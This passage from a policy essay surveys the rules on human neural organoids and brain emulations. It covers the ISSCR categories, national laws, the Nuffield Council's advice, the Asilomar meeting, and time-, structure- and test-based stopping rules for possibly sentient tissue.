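No law would require the laboratory in the grown-brain example to silence its tissue, anaesthetise it or leave out a brainstem. Researchers who grow neural tissue must follow rules about where the cells came from and about any animals they use, but hardly any rules cover the tissue itself.

### What binds researchers now

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body, publishes the best-known international guidelines, which have no legal force of their own. The latest version, 1.2, released in August 2025, changed only the sections on embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells to resemble an early embryo (ISSCR, 2025). The advice on organoids dates from 2021, before DishBrain played Pong and before anyone had kept an organoid alive for five years.

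ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts research by how much oversight it needs. The 2025 update also banned using embryo models for ectogenesis (development outside the womb), according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*.

| Category | Oversight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
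| 1A | Exempt from specialised review | Organoids in a dish; human cells transplanted into animals after birth |
| 1B | Researchers report the work, normally without further review | Human stem cells in an animal embryo that stays in the dish |
| 2 | A specialised review must approve the work first | Human embryos up to 14 days; embryo models; human stem cells in an animal fetus |
| 3 | Not allowed | Ectogenesis with embryo models |

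The exemption in category 1A covers organoids that reproduce "most aspects of organ function". This wording is harmless for a kidney, but a brain's functions include thinking and feeling, so a literal reading could exempt the brain-sized tissue in the grown-brain example.

The ISSCR justifies the exemption by saying there is "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain perception in neural organoids. It warns that ethical issues may arise as organoids mature or as researchers join them together. The exemption is reasonable for today's organoids, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring because no reliable test exists. The guidelines also don't specify what would end the exemption.

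Research that puts human neural cells into an animal's brain is also in category 1A, but it faces closer scrutiny. The reviewing committee needs expertise in stem cells or developmental biology. Researchers should start with small pilot studies, compare the animals with normal ones and keep reporting to a committee that can withdraw animals from the study.

National laws mostly don't cover organoids either. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that Britain's embryo law no longer applies once researchers have taken an embryo apart to make stem cells, and the country's human tissue law excludes material created outside the body. HRA (2026), a statement from Britain's Health Research Authority, puts organoid research within the authority's remit if it involves people or their tissue. Germany limits embryonic stem cell research to lines made before May 2007, but this restriction doesn't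 apply to reprogrammed adult cells. In the United States, federal rules leave organoids made from reprogrammed cells largely unregulated. American universities have separate committees for research on people and on animals, and Hank Greely told Prabhune that organoids are "neither".

Animal law protects the host of a graft, whatever the graft is like. In Britain, the researcher, the laboratory and the project all need licences for experiments on living vertebrates or on cephalopods such as octopuses. British law would therefore protect a mouse with a cortex made of human tissue, but not the same tissue in a dish.

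In April 2025 a national ethics committee in China issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the world's first guidelines specifically on organoid research. According to the Council, which worked from an English commentary, they require specialised ethics committees, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and several kinds of monitoring for signs of consciousness. But the guidelines set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum share of human cells in an animal, so a laboratory can't tell exactly when it has reached a limit.

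No country appears to have made rules for whole brain emulations. The ISSCR's guidelines cover cells, embryos and animals, and British animal law covers living creatures, so a mouse that existed only as software would fall outside both. A laboratory could voluntarily follow Anders Sandberg's suggestion to treat an emulated mouse like a real one.

### Why the Nuffield Council advises against a new law for now

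In its main report on neural organoids, published in May 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics argues that a new law would be premature. Current organoids are models of brain tissue rather than brains, and the Council knows of no evidence that they need legal protection. Parliament also changes laws slowly, so a law about one technology could soon be out of date. But waiting is also risky, because a shocking experiment could push politicians into passing a hasty and poorly targeted law. The Council therefore wants the government to prepare options now, including some that could cover several new biotechnologies.

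In the meantime, the Council recommends soft regulation, meaning guidance that influences researchers without legally binding them. Tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors would write the guidance together, agreeing on a definition of sentience for organoids and listing features that might indicate it. The Council suggests looking at the tissue's complexity, whether it is connected to an animal or a computer, and what the researchers are trying to achieve, such as reproducing a pain response. A worrying feature would lead to closer ethical review but would not automatically stop the work.

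A British Neuroscience Association announcement (BNA, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting have since agreed to set up this alliance, which the Council will coordinate. The association also agrees that no new primary legislation is needed at present. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, similarly call for adaptable rules and for responses proportionate to the concern about consciousness.

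Nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, and universities don't require researchers to register basic research. The Council therefore wants every institution, including companies, to log its organoid projects. It would also like a national record, but admits that no existing body is an obvious choice to keep one and that nobody could compel laboratories to contribute.

Even a complete log might leave out a lot. The Swiss company FinalSpark lets outside researchers stimulate its neural cultures over the internet for about $1,000 a month and doesn't require them to disclose what they are doing, so it could log that somebody had used the tissue without knowing why.

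The Council also wants consent forms to mention organoids when the tissue could realistically be used to make them, and it wants tissue banks to refuse overseas requests for work that would be unlawful or ethically unacceptable in Britain.

The Council's case against legislating now is strong while organoids are the size of a lentil. Soft regulation would be much less likely to restrain the grown-brain laboratory, because the laboratory would have promised a donor his mind and would lose a great deal by stopping. The Council accepts that its approach would not be enough if organoids began to show evidence of emerging sentience. It leaves others to decide what would count as evidence, and that decision would determine when a law was needed.

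### The call in *Science* and the Asilomar meeting

Organoid research often involves laboratories in several countries, so one country's guidance has limited effect. In November 2025, Sergiu Pașca, Paola Arlotta and other scientists, ethicists and lawyers called in *Science* for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". They proposed more centralised oversight, guidance that keeps pace with the research, and a joint effort to involve the public.

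That month Pașca and Greely also held a two-day meeting at Asilomar in California, where 50 years earlier scientists had drawn up safety guidelines for recombining DNA. Pașca told KIOS that this time the goal was to bring people from different fields together and start brainstorming. The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* reports that the participants made no decisions. The researchers agreed that organoids and assembloids were still too simple to need immediate action.

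All the panellists in one session agreed that organoids are not conscious, but their definitions of consciousness involved forming and keeping memories. Memory is a poor test of whether something can suffer, because a person with severe amnesia can still be in pain.

Greely has argued that better rules on donor consent and on animals that receive transplants are a more reasonable priority than organoid pain. According to Lius, his reason is that even the largest organoids have only one or two million neurons. But the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who worked on the ISSCR's organoid guidelines, said his group had taken a "wait and see" attitude and that the technology had become concerning "rather quickly".

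After the meeting, participants described the oversight they would like. John Evans wants a government agency or scientific society to issue guidelines and review them about every three years. Scientists who broke them would face colleagues' disapproval but not prosecution. Kate MacDuffie, a paediatrics researcher at the University of Washington, would strengthen the committees that already review stem cell research at many American institutions. These committees set very different policies, often lack resources and have no consortium for sharing what they learn. The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair prefers a permanent international body, with four to six regional groups advising American institutions.

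Guo-li Ming, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was the only one of the four to call for limits on what researchers try to create. Her examples were organoids that might approach consciousness-like states, have primitive sensory capacities or experience pain.

### How the pain pathway would fare

Pașca's laboratory has already made an assembloid that might come under Ming's limits. Kim and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. They joined organoids modelled on sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex, in the order that a pain signal travels through the body. The assembloid responded in a coordinated way to a chemical that would hurt a person, and its four parts also fired in synchrony. Removing a sodium channel that people need to feel pain disrupted the synchrony, while a mutation linked to an extreme pain disorder made it excessive.

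Pașca says the assembloid can't feel pain because it has the circuit that senses a painful stimulus but lacks the region that registers it as unpleasant. Patient reports support this distinction. After surgery on the cingulate cortex, which helps make pain unpleasant, some people report that they still feel pain but it bothers them less. The assembloid also lacks a brainstem, so theories that locate feeling there imply that it doesn't suffer.

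Pașca's argument would no longer work if researchers added a fifth organoid to supply the missing region. They might have a good medical reason to do this, since distress is much of what makes chronic pain so bad.

| Proposed trigger | Would the four-part assembloid set it off? |
|---|---|
| The ISSCR's current categories | No, although the guidelines mention joined organoids as a possible future concern |
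| The Nuffield Council's suggested markers | Yes, because the researchers set out to model a response to pain |
| Ming's proposed limits | Possibly, if responding to a painful chemical counts as a primitive sensory capacity |
| Jonathan Birch's brainstem rule | No, because nothing in it regulates arousal |
| Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week threshold | Unclear, because comparisons of organoids with fetuses conflict |

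The Nuffield Council's approach gives the most sensible result here. Reviewers could check that the region was missing, approve the work and require a new application before anyone added it. A ban on primitive sensory capacities could block research that might relieve people's pain, probably without protecting anyone.

### Stopping after a fixed time

Most countries prohibit growing human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days, according to BioNews' *Event Review ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group Summary of Findings and Recommendations*. The ISSCR's category 2 covers embryos up to 14 days or until the primitive streak forms, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. Inspectors can easily check this limit, and embryos develop at similar enough speeds for their age in days to indicate their stage of development.

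But a time limit can change. In 2021 The Scientist's *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated* reported that the ISSCR was ending its two-week limit on growing embryos. The society now says that committees could consider longer periods of growth where the law allows it and there is broad public support. The old limit hardly restricted scientists while they had no means of growing embryos for that long.

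If the grown-brain laboratory had to stop in month 3, it would avoid wronging anyone who might develop later. But a general three-month limit would end a lot of harmless work on organoids, many of which are older than that. If the laboratory had to stop in month 12, the tissue might already have been sentient for months. Either limit would treat silenced tissue the same as active tissue, although silenced tissue is much less likely to feel anything.

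The laboratory could also underestimate the tissue's age if it mixed cells of different ages and restarted the count. Arlotta's team found that older cells don't start developing again from the beginning.

A calendar limit would be even less useful for emulations. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would live through nearly four years in 14 days, and a copy of an adult would have an adult's mind from the start.

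The ISSCR has a more flexible rule for embryo models. Researchers propose a time limit based on the stage of development they want to study, report to a committee as they go and ask permission to extend the limit. The guidelines rule out open-ended projects. Organoid researchers could work the same way. The grown-brain laboratory would then at least have to explain why it needed to reach month 12.

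### Stopping when certain structures are present

An advantage of listing forbidden structures is that a committee can check a plan against the list before anyone grows the tissue. Such a list might prohibit joining a cortex to a brainstem or adding the region that makes pain unpleasant.

A simple list of brain regions would include tissue that is very unlikely to feel anything. Annie Kathuria's laboratory has connected a brainstem organoid to other kinds, making what she describes to Undark as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. In *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms* (Pantula, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), she and her co-authors warn that joining more regions doesn't necessarily make them work together as a circuit. The parts may mature at different times, or their axons may grow to the wrong places. Birch's rule avoids including such tissue because it requires a brainstem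 that actually regulates arousal.

A list based on the wrong theory could also miss a sentient system. The grown-brain laboratory could comply with Birch's rule until month 12 by growing the cortex apart from the brainstem, even if the cortex already had experiences. Adding more structures to the list would reduce this risk but would prohibit more research that is harmless.

The list would also have to specify whether a simulated brainstem counts as a brainstem. Otherwise, an emulation could reproduce every listed structure without breaking the rule.

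### Stopping when the tissue passes a test

A functional test, such as checking whether tissue responds to a break in a pattern of pulses, depends on what the system does, so it could apply to both organoids and emulations. In the grown-brain example, the test might stop the work in month 5 because a simple circuit detected missing pulses, even though the circuit felt nothing. It might also let work continue on tissue that could feel pain but couldn't follow a sequence.

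Even a perfect test would find sentience only after it had begun. If the laboratory tested once a month, and the tissue could become sentient at any time between tests, it would be sentient for about two weeks on average before anyone knew. If each test had an independent 70 per cent chance of detecting sentience, the average delay would be nearly a month. The monthly interval and the 70 per cent chance are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic, because a test that misses a certain kind of mind once will probably miss it every time.

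Late detection also changes what the laboratory may do when it stops. Researchers who reach the 14-day limit discard an embryo that almost nobody thinks can feel anything, but discarding tissue that has passed a good test for sentience could kill someone. The rule would have to require the laboratory to call off the overwriting, relieve any pain and appoint somebody independent to decide what happens next. It should also require the laboratory to set aside money before month 3 for the tissue's care, because the laboratory may not be able to pay once it has lost its project.
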